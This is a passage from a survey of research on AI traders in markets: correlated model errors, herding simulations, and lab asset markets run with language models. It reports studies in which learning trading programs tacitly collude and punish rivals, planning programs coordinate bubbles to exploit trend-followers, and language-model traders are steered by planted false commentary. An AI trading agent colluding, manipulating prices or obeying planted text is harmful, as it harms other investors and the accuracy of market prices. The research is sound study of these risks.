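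This supports the idea that prices help weaker forecasters more. It doesn't show that AI traders put the useful information into prices, since human analysts' trades would have the same effect and the test doesn't compare markets with more and less AI trading. The gains are also small in absolute terms.

The other test measured how language models react to a private estimate. Shimao gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same anonymous financial information about a company, along with a made-up private research estimate of its next earnings surprise. Shimao then changed only the estimate and recorded how far each model's forecast moved. Across 50 cases, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6 percent less than the older one's when the models could also see the company's past share returns. Without the returns, the gap was roughly half as large.

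A smaller reaction from a more capable model matches the theory's prediction for β. But the experiment involved no trading or market price, so it provides no evidence about v or how much either model would have bought. The two models, though from one company, also differ in many ways besides their skill at reading public data. Both reacted more strongly to the private estimate when they had the returns, which fits the simple account poorly because extra public data should reduce how much the estimate adds. Shimao's conclusion rests on the increase being smaller for the newer model.

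## What simulations show when traders think alike

In Shimao's model, the errors in investors' private clues cancel out because there are many investors and their errors are unrelated. Traders that use the same language model may misread news in the same way, and then their errors would not cancel. Economists have studied this problem mostly with algebra and simulations.

### Why adding traders stops helping

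Suppose N traders each estimate what an asset is worth, and the price settles at the average of their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two traders have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are N variances of s² each, and N(N − 1) covariances of rs² each. Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N², so

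variance of the average error = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[(1 − r)/N + r].

As more traders join, the term s²(1 − r)/N shrinks toward zero, but s²r stays the same because it does not depend on N. If r, the correlation between traders' errors, is 0.5, the price in a market of a million traders still has about half the error variance of a single trader's guess.

The same result can be put as a number of independent traders. N_eff traders with unrelated errors would produce a variance of s²/N_eff. Setting this equal to the variance above gives

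N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)r],

which tends to 1/r as N grows.

| Traders | N_eff if r = 0 | N_eff if r = 0.1 | N_eff if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The formula applies only to errors. Two traders who both buy because an asset is underpriced also act alike, but their buying moves the price closer to its true value.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, checked the formula with language models in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on which of two answers to a question is true. The errors of ten traders running on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of 0.70, which made the group equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With 5 to 40 traders, the equivalent number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market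 was right 66 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one copy of the model answering alone.

Part of the similarity came from the last stage of training, in which developers usually teach a model to prefer the kinds of answers that raters like. Begin and colleagues compared one family of models before and after this stage and found that it raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. These models are well behind the best ones of 2026, and the test was built around popular misconceptions, on which models that learned from the same texts are especially likely to fail together.

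### Seven models and one simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied trading decisions directly by splitting each order into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the asset's price and its value, and a remainder. The remainder includes reactions to price trends, commentary and the trader's own portfolio. Remainders cancel out if they are unrelated across traders, but leave the floor described above if they are correlated.

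Seven language models responded to the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Ross and colleagues averaged five responses per model and scenario, removed the corrective part with a straight-line fit, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general benchmarks and user ratings, had more similar remainders. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The remainder of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging over many such models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent traders.

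Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The result on companies is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them make only three same-company pairs, so the test could easily miss a real effect. Averaging five responses also removes some of the randomness that would make individual traders differ, so single decisions are probably less correlated than the averages. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainders are not all mistakes. Two capable models may react alike to an analyst's opinion because both have understood it.

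They then built a market with one asset and ran it for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Noise traders placed random orders. The language-model traders received recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. In any one run, they all used the same model. As language-model traders replaced more of the noise traders, the price tracked the true value more closely. This held for all three models tested.

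In markets without noise traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that score lower on general benchmarks had smaller gaps. Gemini, the weakest on those benchmarks, had the smallest because it placed the largest orders for a given difference between price and value.

The improvement is unsurprising because the traders started with an estimate of the true value, and any rule that buys below that estimate and sells above it will beat random orders. The simulation shows that language models can act on such an estimate, but it leaves out the harder part of price discovery, which is working out the value.

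In a further experiment, every language-model trader received eight pieces of commentary each round, all with the false claim that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and instructions to trade on a lower figure. Adding language-model traders now made the price less accurate. When they were the only traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. The share of their orders that pushed the price toward its true value fell from 100 percent with ordinary, mixed commentary to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet.

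This is good evidence that language-model traders can abandon a sound estimate together if they all read the same false story. It doesn't show much about the danger of sharing a model, since the story could have misled a mixture of models too. The simulated market also had no traders who knew the story was false. On a real exchange, a trader who ignored the story could buy cheaply from those who believed it, which would limit the error.

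The size of the error also depends on Ross and colleagues' assumption that the price moves each round by a fixed multiple of the average net order. Sato and Kanazawa's square-root law implies that real prices move less than proportionally when orders get large, so this rule may exaggerate what happens when everyone sells. But the simulated market maker kept its spread fixed at 0.5 percent, whereas a real one might widen it or stop quoting, which would make the fall worse. Each setting had five runs, or three in the commentary experiment, and nobody varied the total number of traders to see whether the floor appeared in the market's prices.

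### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separates similarity in AI traders' opinions from similarity in their rules for when to sell. It simulates AI agents that manage savings for many clients and together hold 5 percent of the market in the main version. The agents trade shares in 20 large US companies, whose returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022.

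Each agent's opinion of a stock combines a component common to all models, one specific to the model's supplier, and one specific to the client. Kohli took the size of the common component from the floor that Ross and colleagues measured, and the suppliers' market shares from chatbot usage, where one company had about 80 percent. With these inputs, the agents' opinions are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of suppliers would raise that number only to 3.5.

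The agents also have automatic selling rules. Half of them reduce their stock holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30 percent halve their holdings once a client's portfolio has fallen 15 percent from its peak. The agents check these rules every day and trade immediately.

Kohli measured how far the agents' trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. This fall was about 1.4 percent when agents held 5 percent of the market and 2.2 percent when they held 15 percent. It did not increase when more clients relied on one supplier's model. An agent that likes one company sells shares in other companies to buy it, so shared opinions distort the prices of individual stocks while purchases and sales roughly balance across the market. When the agents traded more heavily on their opinions, the largest distortions between stocks grew from 3.3 to 4.5 percent,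 but the worst market-wide falls hardly changed.

Selling rules work differently, because they move many clients from stocks to cash at the same time. Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The worst market-wide falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the agents. Ordinary volatility gave little warning of this, since in a ten-year run it was 19.5 percent a year without agents and 19.7 percent when they held 15 percent of the market.

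### Selling that causes more selling

Automatic selling can also feed on itself. Suppose that a 1 percent fall in the market triggers sales that push prices down a further 0.3 percent. That extra fall triggers more sales, worth 0.09 percent, which trigger another 0.027 percent, and so on. If k is the further fall caused by each 1 percent, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The 1 percent fall becomes 1.43 percent when k is 0.3, 2 percent when k is 0.5, 5 percent when k is 0.8 and 20 percent when k is 0.95. If k is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and the fall does not stop by itself.

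In Kohli's formula, k is proportional to the share of the market that rule-following agents hold, to how much they sell after a given price drop, and to how far each sale moves the price. If k were 0.3 when agents held 5 percent of the market, it would be 0.6 at 10 percent and 1 at just under 17 percent. The multiplier would rise from 1.43 at 5 percent to 2.5 at 10 percent.

Kohli's simulated markets stayed far from that point. They use a square-root price impact, so each additional sale moves the price less and the spiral fades. Even with proportional impact and selling rules for every agent, the estimated k reached only 0.06 as the agents' share rose to 20 percent. Most of the market-wide damage therefore came from agents reacting to the same signal on the same day, and their reactions to one another's sales added little. The exception was a test where other traders withdrew from the market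 as volatility rose. When Kohli let them withdraw further, the agents' effect on prices grew without limit in one of three runs.

Kohli then tried several remedies, each in the same simulated markets as the version without it:

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers in place of one dominant one | no effect (+0.2%, give or take 5) |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinions | up to 12% larger |
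| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping agents' trading when their orders surge | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different settings for their selling rules | 52% smaller |
| Slower trading, the cap and different settings together | 63% smaller |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. It still cut the worst falls by 59 to 70 percent when Kohli changed the assumptions about price impact, trading volume, the number of agents and other features of the market.

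In all of those variations, Kohli's agents follow formulas and are not language models, and no other traders step in to buy when the agents sell. Nobody has data on how many real agents use selling rules, so the proportions are assumptions. The finding that opinions matter little for the whole market also depends on the agents' opinions being mostly about which stocks to hold. In a separate test, Kohli gave every agent a falsely pessimistic outlook for five days, and the market fell by about 1.2 percent whether there was one dominant supplier or ten equal ones. Shared opinions can therefore cause market-wide selling if they concern the market as a whole.

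### Would a mixture of models help?

Ross and colleagues doubt that using more AI companies would make markets safer, because they believe capable models make similar errors whoever builds them. They still see similarity between models as the problem, and suggest regularly auditing how alike models behave, training them to be more varied, and changing the inputs each one receives. Kohli shares their doubt because even independent opinions did not prevent market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. When agents traded heavily on their opinions, the worst falls were larger with independent opinions (2.05 percent) than with a single supplier (1.44 percent), apparently because shared opinions created large one-sided positions in individual stocks, which absorbed some of the rule-driven selling. Random noise, a simple version of the input changes that Ross and colleagues suggest, mostly made the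 agents trade more.

Kohli still sees a use for several suppliers, which is to limit the damage when one supplier's model goes wrong. In that case, the market fell by 1.05 percent if the supplier served 80 percent of agents and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. Kohli also recommends model diversity against crowding in individual stocks, and the paper's results give this modest support. When agents traded heavily on their opinions, ten equal suppliers reduced the distortions between stocks by 5 percent, with a margin of error of 3. Making opinions depend more on the individual client reduced them by 15 percent.

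Begin and colleagues found more encouraging results for mixing models. Across four model families, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different developers. Combining two families raised the effective number of independent forecasters from 1.4 to about 2.3. These results are consistent with those of Ross and colleagues, who compared different models from one company with models from different companies and had no pairs of identical traders. Together, the two studies suggest that replacing copies of one model with several different models helps, but only up to the equivalent of two or three independent traders.

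A market with a mix of AI models may also be harder to predict. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), six different language models traded in one simulated market. Outcomes varied between runs with the same six models, and price bubbles sometimes formed after a calm start.

Traders might choose to differ without any rule requiring it, because crowding can cost them money. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the minority game, in which players choose one of two sides and the side with fewer players wins. The eleven players were language models, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro player earned 0.11 points a round more than the others. With two or three Pro players the advantage was gone, and with six they earned 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite players. The Pro players' choices had a correlation of about 0.25, and six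 players who lean the same way are usually in the majority.

Giving each player a private random number did not restore the advantage, and the players' choices rarely followed the number. This was a pilot with one to three runs per setting, so the lone player's edge could be chance. But it suggests that using a popular model may be a disadvantage, which the simulated market of Ross and colleagues leaves out because firms there cannot choose their model. Nobody knows yet whether the disadvantage would be large enough to make real firms choose different models. None of the studies that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviewed had measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

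### Faster crises

Kohli's simulation moves one day at a time, while Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) focus more on what happens within a day. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, they use game theory to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying long-standing weaknesses such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Danielsson, 2026), describes the decision at the start of a crisis as a choice to run or to stay. Financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other. If a shock is mild, it is best to hold on or even buy, and AI systems that do so will steady the market, but if a crisis is coming, it is best to sell before everyone else. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse, one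 of the slowest, lost $5.5 billion.

An example with invented numbers shows how speed changes this choice. Suppose that selling now costs a bank 2, while holding costs nothing if the other banks hold and 10 if they sell first. Selling is then cheaper on average whenever the chance that the others will sell is above 20 percent. If the central bank can lend in time to cut the loss from 10 to 4, the threshold rises to 50 percent, so banks will hold at higher levels of risk. But if the selling is over within an hour, the help comes too late and the threshold returns to 20 percent. Danielsson argues that because official responses work at human speed, an AI system that expects no timely help is more likely to run. A crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

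In this account, similar models make the run more likely. Each system uses falling prices to infer what the others have concluded, and systems with the same model and data tend to reach the same conclusion. That conclusion may be to hold rather than sell, so Danielsson expects AI either to absorb a shock or to amplify it, with fewer outcomes in between.

This argument is about incentives and includes no data on AI systems in a real crisis. Kohli's simulation offers limited support for the concern about speed. It replayed real prices and added agents holding 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points but did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022.

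The argument also weakens the case for Kohli's remedies. Trading over five days saved clients money in the simulation because no agent tried to sell before the others. In a run, the slowest sellers lose the most, so a firm that had agreed to sell slowly would be tempted to break the agreement as soon as it expected others to do so.

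## How trading programs that learn can stop competing

The simulated traders in the previous section did damage by making the same mistake or selling on the same day. Programs that learn from experience could also harm prices by trading less on what they know, and all of them would profit. Explaining why they would profit requires a model in which informed traders choose how much to trade.

### Kyle's game

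Albert Kyle published the standard model of this kind in 1985. In it, an informed trader knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders place orders that add up to a random amount. The market maker sees only the total of all orders, so it cannot tell which orders came from the informed trader. It sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value given that total.

Let v be the true value and v₀ the value that everyone expects beforehand. Suppose that each unit of net buying raises the price by λ, the price impact. An informed trader who buys x units then expects a profit of

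(v − v₀ − λx) × x,

which is largest at x = (v − v₀)/(2λ). Buying more would raise the price of every unit too far. The market maker knows that the informed trader reasons like this and sets λ so that prices are right on average. The two choices fit together only if

λ = σ_v / (2σ_u),

where σ_v is the typical variation in the asset's value and σ_u is the typical size of the noise traders' total order. The price impact is half the ratio of the uncertainty about value to the volume of noise trading.

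If the value typically varies by $10 and the noise traders' total by 1,000 shares, λ is half a cent per share. An informed trader who knows the asset is worth $110, not the expected $100, buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $105 on average. The price moves only halfway to the true value because the informed trader deliberately stops buying there.

When N traders know the value and compete, each buys (v − v₀)/((N + 1)λ), and together they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way from v₀ to v. That is two-thirds of the way with two traders and nine-tenths with nine. Their combined profit in the example falls from an average of $5,000 with one trader to about $4,700 with two and $3,000 with nine.

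The informed traders would therefore like to agree to hold back. Suppose that two of them know that an asset is worth 12 more than expected, and that each unit bought raises the price by 1:

- If they compete, each buys 4. The price rises by 8, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16.
- If they act as a cartel, each buys 3. The price rises by 6, and each earns 3 × 6 = 18.
- If one buys 3 and the other breaks the agreement by buying 4.5, the price rises by 7.5. The cheater earns 20.25 and the other 13.5.

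Cheating on an agreement not to compete is profitable, so economists expect such agreements to collapse unless cheaters are penalized later. People usually have to communicate to arrange this, and regulators look for that communication.

### What the learning programs were given

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced Kyle's informed trader with learning programs, two in most simulations. In each round the programs traded a new asset, much like an option about to expire. The market also had noise traders and investors who ignored news, buying when the price was below its usual level and selling when it was above. The market maker tried to avoid both pricing errors and large holdings of its own.

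Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. A program observed the current asset's true value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. It then chose one of 15 order sizes, and its reward was its trading profit. After each round it replaced the score of the action it had taken with

99% of the old score + 1% of (this round's profit + 0.95 × the best score available in the next situation).

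The programs chose mostly at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest score. They could not communicate and had no information that a rival existed. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended each run only after every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million rounds.

The score for each outcome runs from 0, the profit under competition, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. The programs choose from 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, and 13 of these are smaller than the competitive order. Two programs picking at random would already score about 0.68, so a high score is weak evidence of learned cooperation. How the programs respond to a disturbance is better evidence.

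### Punishing a rival who trades too much

When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news, the programs scored about 0.75 and earned profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. The most they could have earned was about 12.5 percent above that level, as in the earlier example, where a cartel raises profits from 16 to 18.

Dou and colleagues then forced one program to trade more heavily for a single round. It earned more in that round, and the other program lost. In the next round both traded heavily and earned less than usual. An outside order that moved the price could also set off heavy trading. A shock of 0.25 percent of a program's usual order had no effect, but shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all led to heavy trading of a similar size, which faded after about two rounds.

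Trading programs that learn can stop competing by adopting a price-trigger strategy, which economists described decades ago for human cartels. Members hold back while the price stays within a certain range and compete again for a while when it leaves that range. They don't need to communicate, because an unusually large price move suggests that one of them has traded too much.

The programs stopped competing without reasoning about their rivals. While both were choosing at random, large orders earned the most, so both moved toward large orders. Once both were placing them, they earned little, and the scores of large orders fell. Eventually small orders scored higher in rounds that followed a modest price move. Choosing small orders led to another modest move, so the pattern sustained itself. After a strong price move, large orders still scored best, and the return to large orders served as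 the punishment for breaking the pattern.

When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the score fell to zero. This is the paper's most convincing result, because it shows that the same programs, with the same options, learn to compete when they cannot monitor each other.

### Learning to trade too little

With heavy noise trading, the price reveals little about what a rival did, and the punishment strategy disappeared. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more, it still gained at the other's expense, but the other did not respond, and both went back to their old orders in the next round. Profits nevertheless stayed well above the competitive level.

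Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the programs learn. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program loses money, and it lowers its score for that order. It then avoids the order, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If the noise traders had happened to sell, the program would have scored the order too highly, but it would have kept using it and corrected the mistake. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so these lasting underestimates lead programs to drop them more often than they should. Because every program does this, they all profit.

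Dou and colleagues call the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". Two findings support the distinction. More noise reduced profits where programs relied on punishment and raised them where they relied on the bias, so profits were highest when noise was very low or very high. Making the programs value future profits more strengthened the punishment strategy but hardly affected the bias, as expected if only punishment depends on future profits.

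The punishment strategy works only when there is little noise and many investors ignore news. When few do, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders then trade cautiously to protect their advantage, which again makes the price too noisy for monitoring. In those markets, the bias appeared at every level of noise.

The evidence for the bias is weaker than the evidence for punishment. Each program earned about 54 per round in the noisy market, and random choices from the menu would have earned about 53, so programs that had failed to learn which size was best would have produced similar results.

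### Who pays, and what happens to the price

The programs' gains come from different people depending on the amount of noise. These are average profits per round in markets where many investors ignore news:

| Typical size of noise traders' orders | Each program | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

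Investors who ignore news would suffer most of these losses even if the programs competed. By the model's formulas, two competing programs would earn about 49 each, and two cartel members about 55 each. So in the first row, these investors lose about 108 to programs that hold back and would lose about 98 to programs that compete. The extra 10 comes from the lack of competition, and the rest is ordinary adverse selection.

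The price loses more accuracy than one would expect from those profits. If both programs hold back equally, a score of 0.75 means that the price covers about 58 percent of the distance to the true value, compared with 67 percent under competition and 50 percent under a cartel. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of informed orders relative to that of noise orders, and by this measure the price is about 23 percent less informative than under competition. In the market with little noise, though, informed orders are so much larger than noise orders that anyone who knew how the programs trade could still work out the value from the price. The price therefore misleads only people who take it at face value.

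Dou and colleagues also report lower liquidity, which they measure by how much noise trading it takes to change the market maker's holdings by a given amount. In the market with little noise, the lower liquidity would matter little to a noise trader, because the investors who ignore news largely determine the price impact whether or not the programs compete. As the number of programs rose from two to nine, their extra profits shrank and all three measures of market quality improved, although in the market with little noise the extra profits began to shrink only at four programs.

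### Is it collusion?

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion." In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, he counted 322 variants of it in the 44-page Wharton paper and pointed out that to collude is to have a secret agreement, while the paper's abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by trading more, at the others' expense. They concede that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier research on pricing programs. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, gives a practical argument for defining collusion by behavior. Regulators look for communication or intent because people find it hard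 to sustain collusion without them. If programs can sustain it without either, that test will miss trading that does the same harm.

This answers Brown well for the punishment strategy, in which each program's restraint depends on how the other behaves. It is less persuasive for the bias, where neither program reacts to the other. Brown is right that traders who each misjudge their best order have not agreed to anything. The difference also affects the remedy, because Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory or complexity might prevent punishment but make the bias worse.

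Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, asked whether the programs' strategies match economic theory. Dou and colleagues' tests suggest that the punishment strategy comes close to an equilibrium, in which no trader gains by making a small change, but it doesn't meet the theory's strictest requirements.

### Slow learners and new entrants

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their strategies to stabilize. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take between three and 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them, as carmakers do with self-driving cars. In their study, giving the programs more information, such as longer price histories, strengthened the punishment strategy.

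Training in a simulator solves the problem of time, but a program that has learned to cooperate with the rivals in its own firm's simulator may not cooperate with one that another firm trained elsewhere. Goldstein argues that laboratory results should carry over to real markets because programs, unlike people, can't distinguish an experiment from the real thing. That is true of the programs, but the real market also has to resemble the simulated one. In these simulations, the rivals had exact information about the asset's value, and most runs gave them identical learning settings.

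Newer learners such as language models may behave differently. *Ex Machina* compared them with Q-learning programs in a simulated game about withdrawing money from a fund. The Q-learning programs coordinated but withdrew too early. The language models behaved more as economic theory predicts, and their differing beliefs weakened coordination.

A newcomer could also break the pattern. In the example with a gap of 12, suppose that two programs buy 3.5 each, which raises the price by 7. A newcomer that also knows the value and cares only about its own profit would buy 2.5, bringing the total rise to 9.5. The programs' extra profits should attract such newcomers.

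In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues accept that a superior program could disrupt collusion that depends on the bias. But they argue that rivals would upgrade too, until hardly anyone earned extra profits, so no firm would want to upgrade first. They tested this by letting the programs also learn how sophisticated their own learning should be. The programs often settled on less advanced settings, even though each could have gained by upgrading alone. Similar underlying models make this outcome easier to reach but are not essential.

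The test shows that learning programs can avoid an arms race among themselves. But in real markets, firms choose the software, and they don't do it by trial and error over millions of rounds. The firm that upgrades first profits until the others catch up, and this temptation to move first also breaks up cartels. Whether the restraint lasts in real markets probably depends on how few firms have the information needed to enter, which a simulation can't determine.

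### Learning market makers

Market makers, like informed traders, could learn to compete less. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo used Q-learning programs as market makers whose customers may know more than they do. The programs learned to charge for adverse selection, as Glosten and Milgrom's theory predicts, but they also charged more than the competitive price. The markup shrank when more market makers took part.

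In the earlier example, where a fifth of customers are informed, the competitive quotes are 98 and 102. If learning programs quoted 97 and 103, an uninformed customer would lose 3 on average, up from 2, and an informed one would gain 7, down from 8. The market maker would make 1 more per trade.

These programs keep no record of past prices, so they can't punish a rival for undercutting them. The markup must come from how they learn, which independently supports the idea that trial and error can weaken competition without any threat. Threats and trial and error could also weaken competition together. Dou and colleagues' results held when the market maker was also a Q-learning program.

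### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs described so far only react to past outcomes. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein, and Ji, 2026) studies programs that also predict how their trades will change the market later. Its market includes trend-followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

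Informed traders can exploit trend-followers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The informed traders buy so heavily that the price reaches 114. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, pushing it to 120. The informed traders then sell to them, and the price falls back toward 110. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Building a bubble and selling together is harder for several traders to carry out than simply holding back. Once the price reaches 120, each trader would do better to sell just before the others, so no one has an interest in keeping to the plan. Dou calls this time inconsistency. It is also hard to punish a trader for breaking the plan if no large bubble has formed.

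In simulations, the planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which are related to the punishment strategy but more elaborate. When trend-following was strong, the programs created bubbles and then sold together, which made prices more volatile. Goldstein considers this more worrying than the earlier result because it threatens the market's stability as well as the quality of its prices.

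Economists have known since 1990 that well-informed speculators can profit by amplifying trend-following. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents on an exchange where a formula sets the price, and finds that such a market can tip from one pattern of behavior to another. A single trader may be able to carry out simpler kinds of manipulation alone. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports training a program, which uses neural networks instead of a table, to manipulate a simulated price from a limited sample of data. It concludes that such methods can exploit the way orders move prices.

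Dou's result is new because several programs coordinate the scheme without an agreement. Its effect on a real exchange would depend on how much money follows trends and how little arbitrageurs can bet against a bubble, and the simulations assume both. A well-funded trader who knew the asset was worth 110 would sell it at 120, and enough such traders would stop the price from getting there.

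## Laboratory markets in which every trader is a language model

The learning programs in the previous section needed millions of rounds to find a strategy, but a language-model trader can start from a page of written instructions, as a volunteer in an economics experiment does. Economists have therefore rerun old experiments with language models in place of the volunteers. Some use an asset whose value anyone can work out, to test whether traders keep its price at that value. Others divide the facts about an asset among the traders, to test whether trading leads to a price that reflects all of those facts.

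### An asset whose value anyone can work out

In 1988 the economists Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams told volunteers what dividends an asset could pay and then had them trade it, and bubbles still formed and crashed.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version in which the share's value stays constant. Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. Every round, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After the last round, the experimenter buys back all shares for 14 each. A share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.7 a round, which is also the average dividend. Someone who pays 20 gives up 1.0 in interest each round to receive 0.7 on average, and loses 6 at the end unless another trader buys the share at a high price first.

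Henning and colleagues ran three 30-round markets for each of six language models, with copies of the same model as all 20 traders. They also ran 19 markets with people. The root-mean-square gap between the average price and the true value of 14 was about 21 in the human markets. In the language model markets, it ranged from 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 for GPT-3.5. Grok-2 produced a modest bubble and crash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a bubble in the third. Henning and colleagues concluded that the models mostly trade like textbook investors and are poor stand-ins for people.

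In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with almost the same asset. They ran 20 rounds and used 14 models. Averaged across the models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as it does in human markets. The traders also extrapolated from recent prices, and when the price had risen by 10 percent in the latest round, their forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds were 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Their orders followed their forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do.

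Each trader kept notes for its own later use, and Ouyang and Sui had another language model score them for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes contained many more plans to resell at a higher price. Much of the overpricing therefore came from bets on what other traders would pay, not from mistakes about what the asset was worth.

Ouyang and Sui also report that the models share a human bias called the disposition effect, a tendency to sell assets that have gained in value and keep those that have lost. The evidence for this is weaker because they set the purchase price of each trader's initial shares at 14, which is also the true value. A trader who has bought no more shares therefore has a gain exactly when the price is above the true value, which is also when it makes sense to sell. The test controls for the traders' price forecasts but does not fully separate a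 bias from good judgement.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from using different standards. Henning and colleagues compare the models with people, while Ouyang and Sui mainly check whether the models show the same patterns as people. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14 in markets where all traders were copies of one model.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
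|---|---|---|
| People (average price) | 20.7 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | | 0.03 |

Even the worst model in Ouyang and Sui's study strayed only about half as far from the true value as people did in the other study. Bubble size also depended heavily on the choice of model. Six of the 14 models stayed within about 0.6 of the true value, so a few bubble-prone models produced most of the average bubble. Llama 3.1 produced the largest bubble in the study, while Llama 3.3, a newer version from the same developer, produced almost none. All of these models are more than a year old, and since versions differ this much, the results are weak evidence of how current models would trade.

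Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did much worse in the second study, and neither the choice of model nor a lack of information about the value can explain this. Ouyang and Sui told their traders that the value was always exactly 14, whereas Henning and colleagues gave theirs only the facts needed to work it out. But Henning and colleagues also warned their traders that shares bought above 14 near the end might fetch only 14, and that other participants might not always make good decisions. Ouyang and Sui showed their traders only the last three rounds of prices, which may have made a trend more prominent. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, and chance also matters, since a bubble formed in only one of three otherwise identical mixed markets.

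An experiment by Ouyang and Sui provides direct evidence that instructions can create or remove a bubble. They added a sentence or more to every trader's instructions to encourage or discourage one way of thinking. The reported figures appear to be average market prices. Encouraging traders to follow price trends raised the figure from a benchmark of about 17 to 22.3, while discouraging them from extrapolating lowered it to 14.7. Encouraging them to fear losses lowered it to 14.1, almost exactly the true value, although economists usually count that fear as a bias.

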